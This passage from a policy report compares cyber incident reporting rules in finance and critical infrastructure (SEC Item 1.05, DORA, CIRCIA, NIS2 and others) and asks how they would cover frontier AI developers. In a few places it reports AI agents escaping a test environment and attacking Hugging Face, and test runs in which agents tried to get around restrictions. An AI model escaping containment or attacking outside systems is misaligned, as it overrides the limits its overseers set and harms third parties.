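The assumptions are crude, and poor training at Alder would probably raise its chance per account. But that chance would have to be more than 30 times higher for Alder to be as exposed as Birch. The score doesn't show this because its weights reflect harm to a typical defence contractor's network, where no single file is worth as much as a frontier model.

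The department's rule on critical requirements would probably stop both companies from passing, but it wouldn't rank Birch below Alder. A scheme for AI developers could have its own short list of requirements about the weights that a company must meet whatever its total score. It could also report the weakest result next to the average. If an attacker has a 1%, 1% and 40% chance of success on three routes to the weights, the average is 14%, but a competent attacker will take the 40% route.

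### Improving the score without improving security

Once a number affects a company's contracts, fines or reputation, managers have a reason to improve that number in the easiest way. They can move effort from unmeasured risks to measured ones, or reclassify a failure as a temporary deficiency. Mitch and colleagues warn of a "checklist mentality", in which firms do only the minimum. They think this is more likely when the government sets the rules without much support from industry.

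A badly chosen metric can make things worse. The nuclear scram count includes shutdowns that operators order by hand, so if a plant is one scram away from a white rating, its crew has a small reason to hesitate before shutting down the reactor. Similarly, a developer that had to publish its count of detected intrusions might put less effort into detecting them.

It's hard to say how common such behaviour is. FISMA ratings provide a little evidence against the most pessimistic view. If agencies had learned to game them, the share rated effective should have climbed steeply, but it rose only from 30% in 2020 to about 35% in 2022. However, independent inspectors give those ratings, and agencies don't compete for customers. AI developers that scored themselves would have more to gain from gaming their scores and more freedom to do so.

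One answer is to change the questions. From 2023, FISMA inspectors were to assess the core metrics every year and the others in a two-year cycle, so an agency couldn't concentrate permanently on one short list. But rotation makes trends harder to follow, and it works best if companies don't know the questions in advance. According to CISA's 2025 document, the metrics were to be reviewed in 2026, but Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) used the same 20 core and five supplemental metrics, so agencies could have prepared for those questions a year ahead.

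Testing the reported numbers is probably more effective. Suppose a developer reports that all its 10,000 accounts have phishing-resistant login, when 200 don't. An assessor who checks 50 accounts at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 200. Checking 150 raises that to about 95%. If only the ten accounts with access to the weights lack phishing-resistant login, a random sample of 150 will probably miss them all, so the assessor should check every account with that access.

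An assessor could test the outbound limit just as directly by creating a terabyte of dummy data, storing it with the same protections as the real weights, and trying to copy it out on a date the security team doesn't know. The test would show how fast the data left and how long it took someone to stop it, without putting the real weights at risk.

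## How cyber reporting has worked in finance

Years ago, financial regulators settled some of the questions that AI regulators now face, such as how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and who gets the report. Four rules cover most of the range of their answers.

The best-known cyber reporting rules in finance come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the American public. Its 2023 rules require two kinds of public report. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which listed companies announce important events, requires an incident report. Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for disclosures outside the accounts, requires a yearly practice report.

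The other three rules mostly produce confidential reports. Since May 2022, US bank regulators have required banks to report serious disruption to them within 36 hours. New York's Department of Financial Services applies its cyber regulation, Part 500, to the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most kinds of financial company since January 2025.

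| | SEC rules | US bank regulators | New York's Part 500 | EU's DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | A reasonable shareholder would consider the incident important | Actual harm to a system, plus material disruption of banking services, a major business line or financial stability, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Likely material harm to operations, ransomware in a material part of the systems, or a duty to notify another authority | Effect on a critical service, plus either malicious access that could lose data or two of six further tests |
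| Reporting clock | Four business days from the company's decision that the incident is material | 36 hours from the bank's determination | 72 hours from the firm's determination; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Four hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness |
| Recipient | The public | The bank's main federal regulator | Department of Financial Services | National financial supervisor |
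| Content of the incident report | Nature, scope, timing and impact | No set form; a phone call or email will do | Online form, with updates | Standard templates for a first, an intermediate and a final report |
| Practice report | Yearly public description of risk processes and oversight | None | Yearly certificate of compliance or admission of non-compliance | Review of risk management, if the supervisor asks |

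### Materiality and the four business days

The SEC's threshold for reporting a cyber incident is whether it is "material", a term American courts defined decades before the rule. The SEC (2023) explained in its final rule that a fact is material if there is a substantial chance that a reasonable shareholder would think it important when deciding whether to invest. There is no numerical cutoff, such as a percentage of revenue or a number of customers. If there is doubt, the company should resolve it in favour of investors.

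Companies often have to apply this test before they know what an intruder took. In *Basic v. Levinson*, one of the cases the SEC cites, the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. As a rough guide:

expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the harm

If a company with $1 billion in yearly profit sees a 10% chance that an intruder copied records whose exposure would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $50 million, or 5% of profit. Many shareholders would want to know that. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $500,000, which few would care about. Courts have never turned this into a formula with a cut-off, and a small loss can still be material if it reveals something important about the business, such as a bank's inability to keep its customers' money safe.

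The SEC gives a company four business days to report an intrusion, the same deadline as for other events on Form 8-K. The period starts when the company decides that the intrusion matters to investors, because it usually can't tell on the day it finds the intruder. If the period started on discovery, companies would file many reports about trivial events and many others with nothing useful in them.

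The drawback is that the company controls when the four days start. If a company discovers an intrusion on Monday 1 June 2026 and decides on Monday 22 June that it is material, its filing is due on Friday 26 June, 25 days after discovery. If the four days ran from discovery, the filing would be due on 5 June. The SEC foresaw that companies might put off the decision, and the adopted rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. To enforce that requirement, the SEC would have to reconstruct what managers knew on each day, much as a state regulator would under the "reasonable belief" tests in the AI laws.

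The bank regulators' 36-hour deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline, like the SEC's four-day deadline, run from the company's determination. If a bank takes a week to decide that a disruption is serious, none of the three deadlines starts to run until that week is over, so the two shorter ones are less strict than they look.

### DORA's numerical tests

DORA replaces much of this judgement with fixed tests. An incident is "major" only if it affects a critical service. It must also either involve malicious access that could lead to data loss or meet at least two of six other tests, most of which have a numerical threshold or a yes-or-no answer.

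A fictional American banking group, listed in New York, has a subsidiary in Ireland. At 9:00 on a Monday, attackers flood the subsidiary's payment service with traffic and take it offline for three hours. They don't get into any system. The subsidiary loses €400,000, and the group's yearly profit is €2 billion.

| Test | DORA's threshold | The outage | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Among others: over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, or over 10% of daily transactions | 150,000 of 2 million clients (7.5%); 6% of transactions | Yes, on the number of clients |
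| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over two hours' downtime for a critical service | Three hours' downtime | Yes |
| Geography | Effects in at least two EU countries | Ireland only | No |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the business or its compliance | None | No |
| Reputation | Press coverage, repeated complaints, loss of clients or failure to meet regulatory duties | Irish newspapers covered it | Yes |
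| Cost | Over €100,000 | €400,000 | Yes |

The outage meets four of the six tests, and two are enough to classify it as major. If the subsidiary does so at 13:00, its first notice is due at 17:00 the same day. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report, with the root cause, within a month of the intermediate one.

The group would almost certainly not have to report the same outage to the SEC. The loss is 0.02% of the group's profit, no data left the bank, and the service was back before lunch. The group's lawyers would check whether large customers were threatening to leave or the attack had exposed a weakness in the parent's own systems. If neither was true, they would have nothing to file. The bank regulators' rule probably wouldn't apply to the parent either, since 150,000 Irish clients are unlikely to be a material portion of a large group's customers.

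The results differ because the rules have different purposes. Supervisors want to hear about a three-hour payments outage so that they can check whether other banks are under attack, while shareholders mostly want to know about events that change the company's value. DORA also covers accidents, so a faulty software update with the same effects would count, whereas the SEC's definition requires an "unauthorized occurrence".

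Fixed thresholds make the decision faster and easier to check, but they treat companies of very different sizes alike. A cost of €100,000 might be a serious loss for a small payment firm, but it is 0.005% of the fictional group's profit, so almost any incident that needs outside consultants may meet that threshold at a big bank. Requiring an incident to meet two thresholds reduces this problem but does not remove it. The numbers also depend on definitions. A bank that counts only clients whose payments failed will report fewer affected clients than one that counts everyone who could not log in.

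Article 22 of DORA requires the EU's three financial supervisory authorities to publish yearly figures on major incidents, covering at least their number, nature, effects and costs. The figures are aggregated and don't name companies, so readers can't use them to choose a safer bank. Readers can compare one year with another, although a rise could mean either more attacks or more firms learning to fill in the reporting templates.

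### What companies have filed under Item 1.05

The SEC's rule has produced few filings. Roughly two dozen companies used Item 1.05 in its first year, which began in December 2023, though counts vary, partly because some include amendments. That is about one in 200 exchange-listed companies in the United States, of which there are about 4,700, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026).

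Several early filers did not say the incident was material. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that state-backed hackers had read senior staff's emails, but that the attack had no material impact on its operations. UnitedHealth filed in February 2024, a day after finding intruders in the systems of its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare. It attributed the attack to suspected state-linked hackers and had not determined that a material financial impact was likely. The attackers turned out to be a criminal ransomware group, and the attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion that year.

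Other filings have been more useful to investors. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customer data, and estimated the cost at between $180 million and $400 million. It filed within days of receiving a ransom demand. Its security team had noticed support workers looking at data without good reason in earlier months, but Coinbase did not file a report about that access until it connected it with the extortion attempt.

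SEC staff thought companies were reporting too many incidents under Item 1.05. In May 2024, the director of the division that reviews company filings reminded companies that the item was only for material incidents, and that reporting immaterial ones there could confuse investors. He suggested reporting other incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary announcements.

Companies seem to have taken the advice. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities trade groups, reports that Item 1.05 filings fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025. Companies made about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01 between the staff statement and the letter of April 2026. The trade groups chose these figures to support their case for repealing the rule, but the shift is what one would expect from the guidance.

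A filing under Item 1.05 should now be more informative than it was in early 2024, because a company that uses the item has presumably concluded that the incident is material. The number of filings is still hard to interpret, because ten in a year might mean that only ten listed companies had a serious incident, or that others had one but judged it not quite material.

### The annual descriptions

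Item 106 requires companies to describe their processes, "if any", for assessing and managing cyber risk. They must also say whether such risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to, and explain how the board and managers oversee them. The SEC had found that this information was hard to locate because companies scattered it around their annual reports, often among unrelated risks. It therefore required a fixed heading and machine-readable tags.

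Investors can now find the text easily, but they may not learn much from it. SIFMA describes "notable convergence" in the disclosures, with companies giving similar accounts of their frameworks, reporting lines and response plans, partly because they copy their peers. The trade groups have an interest in making the rule look useless, and they don't measure the similarity. They are probably right about the convergence, though, because the rule requires descriptions of processes, and most large companies have similar committees and follow the same published standards. The two fictional developers in the previous section, one with 12 accounts that could read its model weights and one with 400, could truthfully publish the same Item 106 paragraph.

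The SEC's 2022 proposal would have made companies disclose any board members' expertise in cybersecurity, but the SEC dropped this requirement. Some commenters wanted companies to report standardised ratings of each incident's severity, or the value of stolen intellectual property, but the SEC's summary of the final requirements includes neither. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had also suggested that companies explain the main factors behind their materiality decisions, which would have made those decisions easier to question.

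The trade groups also complain that Item 106 gives attackers a "roadmap". This is hard to reconcile with their first complaint, because if companies all publish the same bland description, attackers can't learn much from it about any one of them. SIFMA gives a more specific example, that naming the officers responsible for security helps criminals impersonate them. A regulator could solve that by asking for less about job titles and more about results.

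### Enforcement

The SEC's most ambitious cyber case failed. Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software and used it to enter customers' networks. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security for misleading investors. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including those about the Form 8-K the company filed after the attack. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

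The judge allowed only the SEC's claims about a "security statement" on SolarWinds' website, which described strong passwords and tight access controls. The SEC alleged that employees knew the company was not following those practices. The ruling suggests that a precise public claim about security can support a case against a company even when a vague warning about risk does not. Frontier developers now publish similar security statements in their safety frameworks.

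The SEC had more success against four companies hit by the SolarWinds attack or related intrusions. In October 2024, Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. These penalties were small for companies of their size. Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had copied gigabytes of its data. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected that the SEC was treating victims of a crime as the perpetrators. All four cases concerned statements made before Item 1.05 existed, so they are weak evidence of how strictly the SEC would police a late materiality decision.

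New York has enforced its rule more directly, because Part 500 makes each firm certify every year that it complied. In 2021, the broker National Securities Corporation paid $3 million after the state found that it had failed to report two breaches and had falsely certified its compliance for 2019, although it had not fully introduced multi-factor login. The regulator compared the signed certification with the facts and did not have to prove that investors had lost money or that anything was material.

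Under a 2023 amendment to the state's rule, a firm that did not materially comply must say so instead of certifying compliance, identify the sections it failed to meet, and give a timetable for fixing the problems. Both its top executive and its head of security must sign. This is still self-attestation, but the executives of a firm with a gap must either admit it or personally sign a statement that may be false, whereas a firm writing an Item 106 description can leave the gap out.

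### The campaign to repeal the SEC's rules

On 22 May 2025, the five trade groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) notes that their concerns matched those Peirce and Uyeda had already raised. In a letter of April 2026, the groups also asked the SEC to rescind Item 106, or at least to narrow it.

The banks mainly argue that a company may have to file publicly while attackers are still in its network, which alerts them that they have been found and shows other criminals where to look. Banks already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements, according to SIFMA, and more are coming under CIRCIA, a federal law on critical infrastructure. A confidential report lets officials warn other banks before the attackers know they have been found. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape,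 2026) reports that the same groups were asking Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of threat information, so they oppose such early public disclosure rather than all reporting.

Under the rule, a company can delay its filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. SIFMA argues that this exception is too narrow and too slow, since a company must take details to the FBI or another agency during the most uncertain days of an investigation. An incident that threatens only the company and its customers also might not qualify.

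A second group of arguments concerns liability. Investors can sue over a mistake in an Item 1.05 filing, and the facts often change in the first weeks, as UnitedHealth's did. The banks add that insurers may use an early filing to refuse a claim, and that criminals use the rule for extortion by threatening to report victims who don't pay. In November 2023, the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed the group's attack. Companies did not yet have to comply with Item 1.05, so the complaint had no legal basis. Such a threat would also be much less effective against a company that had already filed.

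The trade groups' last argument, and their weakest, is that the growth of Item 8.01 filings makes Item 1.05 unnecessary. Companies made those filings while a mandatory rule was in force, and a company that expects to have to disclose an incident soon has less to lose by announcing it voluntarily. Without the rule, some would probably not disclose incidents. Companies had the same voluntary options before the rule, yet the SEC wrote in 2023 that under-disclosure had persisted despite its 2011 and 2018 guidance.

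Investors made most of their arguments earlier, when the SEC proposed the rules. Supporters said that companies were not disclosing enough for investors to make informed decisions, and one added that faster disclosure would reduce insider trading. The Investor Advisory Committee backed both the incident report and the annual description. Investors can also fairly object to the banks' preference for confidential reports, because shareholders can't use information that only a bank supervisor sees.

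The petition has attracted little comment. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists three letters, compared with more than 150 for the 2022 proposal. The three letters came from a Texas bank holding company, a manufacturers' association, and a group of consumer and privacy organisations that includes Consumer Reports.

Both items were still in force in late 2026, and the SEC had apparently not proposed to repeal either, though it still may. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, is reviewing Regulation S-K line by line, and Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106. National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* expected a proposal called "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices" that might cover cybersecurity. Atkins wants companies to disclose only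 what is material. That is a stronger argument against Item 106, which requires companies to describe their processes, than against Item 1.05, which already uses materiality as its test. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) still expected the agency to scrutinise what companies say about cyber risk.

### What this means for AI developers

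Item 1.05 applies only to companies with public investors, which have long included Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to list in early October 2026, so they had no duty to file under the SEC's rules when their incidents happened. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which does not bring them under the SEC's rules.

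An SEC proposal would give every newly public company at least five years of reduced disclosure, according to A&O Shearman. The firm's examples of relief concern audits of financial controls and executive pay, not cyber incidents. If Items 1.05 and 106 survive, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore probably have to comply with them soon after listing.

Even then, the materiality test would fit them poorly. It measures a developer's own loss, the L(own) of the earlier formula, and counts harm to outsiders only if it costs the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A larger company can also lose more before it has to report. Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. If a thief copied one of its models and Alphabet lost $500 million in sales as a result, that would be about 0.14% of revenue, and the company might reasonably decide that the loss was not material. For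 a developer with $2 billion in revenue, the same loss would be 25%, and the company would have to file, even though the stolen model could be equally dangerous to everyone else in both cases.

Breaches by a model fit even less well. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's systems that jeopardises that company's own systems or information. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through OpenAI's systems, which easily meets the first half of the definition, but most of the danger was to Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the agents also jeopardised the integrity of OpenAI's systems by escaping from a test environment, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether investors would care. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system is a clearer case, because it would have met the definition and investors might well have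 wanted to know that an intruder had read about the company's latest technology.

DORA's approach could be adapted more easily, though not by copying its numbers. Quietly copying model weights would cause no downtime, affect no clients that day and impose a cost that nobody could estimate for months, so the theft would not meet most of the six tests. Only the rule on malicious access would cover it, because that rule doesn't depend on how much harm has already happened. For weight theft, an AI regulator would need a similar trigger, like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Numbers would be more useful for breaches by models, which can be measured by how many outside organisations an agent entered or how many hours it ran before somebody stopped it.

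New York's rules have the most direct link to AI because the RAISE Act puts its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which administers Part 500. Both set a 72-hour reporting deadline. The department has experience checking firms' signed compliance certificates against what the firms actually did. The RAISE Act does not require developers to sign a certificate, but the department could try to use its rule-making power to make them, like banks, either certify compliance or list the gaps.

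## How cyber reporting has worked in critical infrastructure

American electricity companies have had to report cyber incidents for longer than most industries, and in some years they reported none. In 2021, officials wrote a much broader rule for pipeline operators in the three weeks after criminals forced the shutdown of the East Coast's main fuel line. Congress then passed a law for all critical infrastructure, and the government has spent more than four years working out what companies must report under it. Much of the difficulty has been setting a reporting threshold low enough that officials hear about attacks before the damage is done, but high enough that they don't have to search for the serious reports among thousands of trivial ones.

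### The grid's empty record

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Until 2021, a utility had to report a cyber incident only if the incident had compromised or disrupted a "reliability task", such as balancing supply and demand. Utilities reported no incidents under this standard in 2015 or 2016. A Department of Homeland Security team that helped with attacks on industrial systems handled 46 incidents in the energy sector in 2015 and 59 in 2016. The Department of Energy, which has its own form for grid disturbances, received four reports of actual or suspected cyberattacks in 2016.

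These counts cover different things, so they don't prove that utilities hid a hundred attacks. The Homeland Security figures include oil and gas companies, and some of the incidents may have been minor. The utilities were probably following the standard, which did not cover intrusions that had not yet done any harm.

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending at least six months inside the power companies' networks. An American utility in the same position would have had no duty to report until the hackers interfered with its operations. By then, a report would have been too late to help that utility, though it might still have warned others.

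In July 2018 FERC ordered NERC to widen the definition of a reportable incident, citing the lack of reports in 2015 and 2016 as evidence of a gap. The new standard, CIP-008-6, took effect in January 2021 and also covers attempts to compromise a utility's control systems or the electronic barriers around them. A utility must report an actual compromise within one hour of determining that it occurred, and an attempt by the end of the next day. As far as it can, it must say what the attack affected, how the attackers got in, and how far they got.

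Defining an attempt is difficult because automated scans hit any large company's firewall all day, and nobody wants a report on each one. NERC left each utility to write its own criteria, so two utilities can classify the same probe differently. Reports seem to have remained rare, and in 2022 NERC opened a project to revise the threshold again.

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois resemble the old grid standard because they require a developer to report the theft of model weights only after it has led to death or injury. The federal FRONTIER Act would remove that condition but would not cover failed attempts. A rule for AI developers could copy the grid's two deadlines, with a short one for reporting that someone has gained access to the weights and a longer one for reporting a serious attempt. The regulator would have to define "serious" itself, or reports would vary between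 developers as they do between utilities.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Colonial shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It contacted the FBI, but no rule required it to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA's acting director told senators his agency learned of the attack from the FBI.

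Later that month the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, ordered the most important pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours. A year later it extended the limit to 24 hours. The first order covered any unauthorised access, any malicious software on an operator's systems, and events that the operator was still investigating, so an operator apparently had to report even a common virus on an office laptop.

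TSA could move this fast because it used emergency directives, which don't require public consultation. It has since been turning them into permanent rules through the normal, much slower process. After a serious theft of model weights, an AI regulator might also have to choose between issuing a quick order with a crude threshold and spending years on a careful rule.

### What CIRCIA requires

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, extends reporting to the rest of critical infrastructure. A covered organisation must report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It must report the payment even if the attack itself was too minor to report.

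Congress left most of the details to CISA, which set them out in CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule of more than 100 dense pages. An incident would count if it led to any of four results:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organisation's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
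- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver services
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider

The fourth has no minimum severity. If an intruder guesses a password and reads a few unimportant files, the company probably has nothing to report, but if the intruder gets to those files by breaking into the company's cloud provider, the company has 72 hours to report it. The difference exists because a compromised supplier may have exposed hundreds of other customers who don't know it yet.

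If CISA suspects, even from a news story alone, that an organisation has failed to report, it can first request information. If the organisation doesn't answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena, and if the organisation doesn't comply, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. Officials can also start proceedings to bar the organisation from federal contracts. Lying in a report is a crime, but the proposal, unlike the AI laws, includes no fine for filing late. A company caught not reporting mainly risks having to supply the information it should have reported.

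The proposal would also require an organisation to keep its logs, its messages with the attackers and any forensic reports for at least two years after its last required report. The AI laws lack this requirement. California, New York and Illinois could usefully add it, because their regulators would need such records to enforce the reporting deadlines.

### Who is covered, and at what cost

CISA proposed to cover any organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that is too big to count as a small business, plus others whose function is important enough to cover them regardless of size. For example, the rule would cover hospitals with 100 or more beds. It would also cover much smaller rural hospitals officially designated "critical access", because they may be the only source of emergency care for miles. The state AI laws have no equivalent test based on function, so most of their duties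 don't apply to a small company with a very capable model.

CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033. Assuming reporting began in early 2026, as the timetable then implied, that is about 26,000 reports a year, or one a year for every 12 organisations. When the proposal came out, Federal News Network reported that CISA expected tens of thousands of reports in the first year.

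CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. Industry's share comes to about $4,400 per organisation over the whole period. The largest part of that would go on reading and understanding the rule. Submitting reports would cost less than keeping the records.

The number of reports is a bigger problem than the cost of writing them. If each report took an analyst four hours, 26,000 reports would occupy about 58 people full time. CISA held public meetings on the rule in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that several participants expected the threshold to overwhelm the agency with low-value reports. CISA asked participants for specific wording and objective criteria but did not promise any changes.

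An AI regulator would receive reports from far fewer companies than CISA. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to cover no more than 15. If each filed two reports a week, the regulator would receive 1,560 a year, about 6% of CISA's expected load. So a regulator of frontier developers can set a lower reporting threshold than CISA can, at least for attacks by people.

Reports of attempts by AI agents are harder to keep to a manageable number. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs when it looked for incidents like the three it disclosed in July 2026. If an agent had tried to get around a restriction in 1% of those runs, a rule that required a report of every attempt would have produced 1,410 reports from one company's review. The rule would need either a further condition, for example that the agent reached a system outside the test, or a monthly total instead of separate reports.

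### Would AI developers have to report?

The proposed criteria do not name AI developers, but they would probably cover the large ones. Information technology is one of the 16 critical sectors, and the criteria would cover companies in those sectors that are too large to count as small businesses. For a software publisher, that limit is about $47 million in yearly revenue. The criteria would also cover any company, whatever its size, that knowingly provides software or IT services to the federal government, or whose software has certain powerful functions, such as controlling access to data. OpenAI has offered ChatGPT to federal agencies since 2025, so it would struggle to argue that the rule did not apply to it.

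The sector test is open to some dispute. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that CISA relies on sector descriptions from earlier government plans, many from 2015, which were not written to determine who a law applies to. Many participants in the June meetings wanted CISA to drop the size test. If it does, a frontier developer with no government customers might be covered only if its software met one of the technical criteria.

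The theft of a covered developer's model weights would almost certainly count as a substantial loss of confidentiality under CIRCIA, so the developer would have to report it within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. The law, which Congress passed months before ChatGPT came out, could therefore close much of the gap that the state AI laws leave.

It is less clear whether the earlier breaches of developers would have to be reported. If the data-collection platform behind the April 2026 theft of an Anthropic key belonged to a supplier, the theft would probably count as access through a compromised supplier, which is reportable even without serious harm. If the platform was Anthropic's own, the company would first have to decide whether the loss was substantial. OpenAI could have decided that the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system was not substantial, but CISA could have tested that judgement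 by sending a request for information after the New York Times published the story.

CIRCIA mostly doesn't cover breaches by a model, because it applies to incidents that an organisation "experiences". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face would have had to report the incident if it was large enough or had federal customers, but it could not have named the attacker. OpenAI would have had to report only if its agents had also seriously compromised its own systems.

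### Four years from law to rule

CISA roughly met Congress's deadline for proposing the rule but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) describes the delays that followed. CISA set a new target of May 2026, citing the volume of comments and a wish to streamline the rule. In February it announced public meetings for March and April, which Mondaq's *CISA Announces Town Halls Seeking Input On CIRCIA Implementation* (2026) describes as a limited chance to comment on scope and burden. A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding then delayed the meetings until June, when more than 1,200 people took part.

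CISA missed the September target as well. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), it sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Federal records showed the rule still under review on 11 November (MeriTalk, 2026), and there was no sign of publication by the end of the month. The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until the rule is published, nobody outside the government will know which organisations and incidents the final version covers.

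Part of the delay was bad luck, but most of it came from how Congress wrote the law. Congress set the two deadlines but left CISA to decide who must report and which incidents count, for hundreds of thousands of organisations in industries as different as dams and banking. The state AI laws avoid this delay by putting their definitions in the statutes, so they could take effect within about a year of passing, but correcting a bad definition, such as the one for weight theft, takes another act of the legislature.

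The FRONTIER Act defines an incident in the bill itself and would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for company frameworks. CISA had three times as long, 18 months, between its proposal and its deadline, and it is now more than a year past that deadline. The Under Secretary would have far fewer companies to consult, but would also have to set up a new office.

### The EU's NIS2 Directive

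The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general law on the security of important services, splits the incident report into stages. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification with a first assessment within 72 hours. A final report, with the likely root cause, is due a month after that notification. Staged reporting is a sensible answer to the complaint that companies know too little after three days, since the early warning has to include little more than whether the incident looks malicious and could affect other countries. CIRCIA addresses the same complaint by letting an organisation report what it knows and add the rest later.

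Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others. Organisations can therefore report an incident before it does harm. National authorities can interpret the definition's general terms differently, and many governments were late in passing their own versions of the law. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states.

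For cloud providers, data centres and some other digital services, the Commission has replaced the general words with specific tests. These include a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, and the theft, or possible theft, of the company's trade secrets. Secret model weights should easily qualify as trade secrets, so a developer that also runs a cloud service, such as Google or Microsoft, would probably have to report their theft under NIS2. A developer that rents its computers might not be covered at all.

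| | US grid standard | US pipeline directives | CIRCIA, as proposed | EU's NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Compromise of grid control systems, or an attempt | Broad, with any unauthorised access or malicious software in the first version | Substantial loss or disruption, or any access through a compromised supplier | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others, actual or possible |
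| Reporting clock | One hour from determination; end of the next day for attempts | 24 hours from identification, at first 12 | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | 24 hours from awareness, then 72 hours, then a month |
| Recipient | CISA and the industry's information-sharing centre | CISA | CISA | National authority or response team |
| Frontier developers covered | No | No | Probably the large ones | Mainly those with cloud services or data centres |

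National authorities send anonymous summaries of NIS2 reports every three months to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA has longer experience with telecom companies, which had to report serious outages under an earlier law that NIS2 has absorbed. It counted 168 telecom incidents for 2021. System failures caused about 60% of them and malicious acts about 8%, so the total is a poor measure of hacking.

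ENISA also measures each outage in "user hours", the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage in hours. A three-hour outage affecting 100,000 people and a 30-hour outage affecting 10,000 both come to 300,000 user hours. Regulators can therefore compare short outages that affect many people with long ones that affect few. For breaches by a model, a regulator could similarly multiply the number of outside systems an agent entered by the hours it had access to them.

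### One incident, several reports

In a 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements in effect, run by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. Every state also has its own data breach law.

Suppose a frontier developer is listed on a stock exchange and works for the Defense Department, and CIRCIA's rule is in force as proposed. At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that someone has copied a model's weights and some sensitive defence information. It must report to CISA and the Defense Department by 9:00 on Thursday. If it sells the model in Europe and follows the EU's Code of Practice, it must also report to the AI Office by Saturday. If it decides on Wednesday that the theft is material to investors, it must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission by Tuesday 9 March. If the FRONTIER Act had passed,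 it would also have to report to the Commerce Department by Thursday. The engineers trying to remove the intruder would also have to supply the facts for all five reports.

CIRCIA includes an exception that would avoid some duplicate reporting. An organisation would not have to report to CISA if it had already reported to another federal agency, subject to four conditions. The other report must be legally required, contain substantially similar information, and reach CISA by CISA's deadline, and the two agencies must have a public agreement to share it.

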